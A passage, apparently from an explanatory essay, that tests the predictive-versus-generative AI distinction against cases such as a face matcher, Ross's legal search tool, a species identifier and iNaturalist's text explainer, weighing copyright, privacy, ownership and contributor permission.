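| Image generator | Generative | Sometimes | If it reproduces a photo | If it can depict real people | An outside company | Rarely |

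### Where the tests and the line give different answers

No column in the table cleanly separates the four predictive systems from the two generative ones. The expression column comes closest, so the distinction works tolerably well for many copyright questions. Even there, a face matcher that displays the photos it finds conveys more of a photographer's work than a generator that never reproduces a photo.

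Ross's legal search tool is the clearest exception. The Foundation would have excused it because it conveys none of the Westlaw editors' expression, but Ross built it to take Westlaw's customers. In that respect, it resembles an image generator used to sell robin pictures to a photographer's clients. A rule that favoured all predictive training would have let Ross win.

The face matcher is harmful because a stranger can use it to find out who somebody is, and the line between predictive and generative AI doesn't capture that harm. The matcher doesn't replace anyone's photos and may not show anyone's creative expression. An image generator that draws only birds doesn't create this privacy risk, so someone who cares mostly about privacy should worry more about the predictive system.

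A change of owner can change the answers to questions about consent, attribution and copyright, but the distinction between predictive and generative AI doesn't capture this. If the nature site sold its species identifier to a drone manufacturer, the model would still be predictive, with the same weights and outputs. But an outside company would control it, and contributors might have to pay for what they had helped to build.

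The text explainer is the hardest case for all the tests. It would have stayed on the site where people wrote the comments, identified hardly anyone and helped beginners. It does better on control and benefit than the face matcher or Ross's search tool. Many contributors were still furious about it, partly because they expected explanations based on their own work to contain confidently stated mistakes. Unlike the five tests, the distinction between predictive and generative AI accounts for that objection.

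They also leave out permission. iNaturalist's eventual demonstration was still generative, and most of its row in the table would stay the same, but it used remarks only from staff and willing volunteers.
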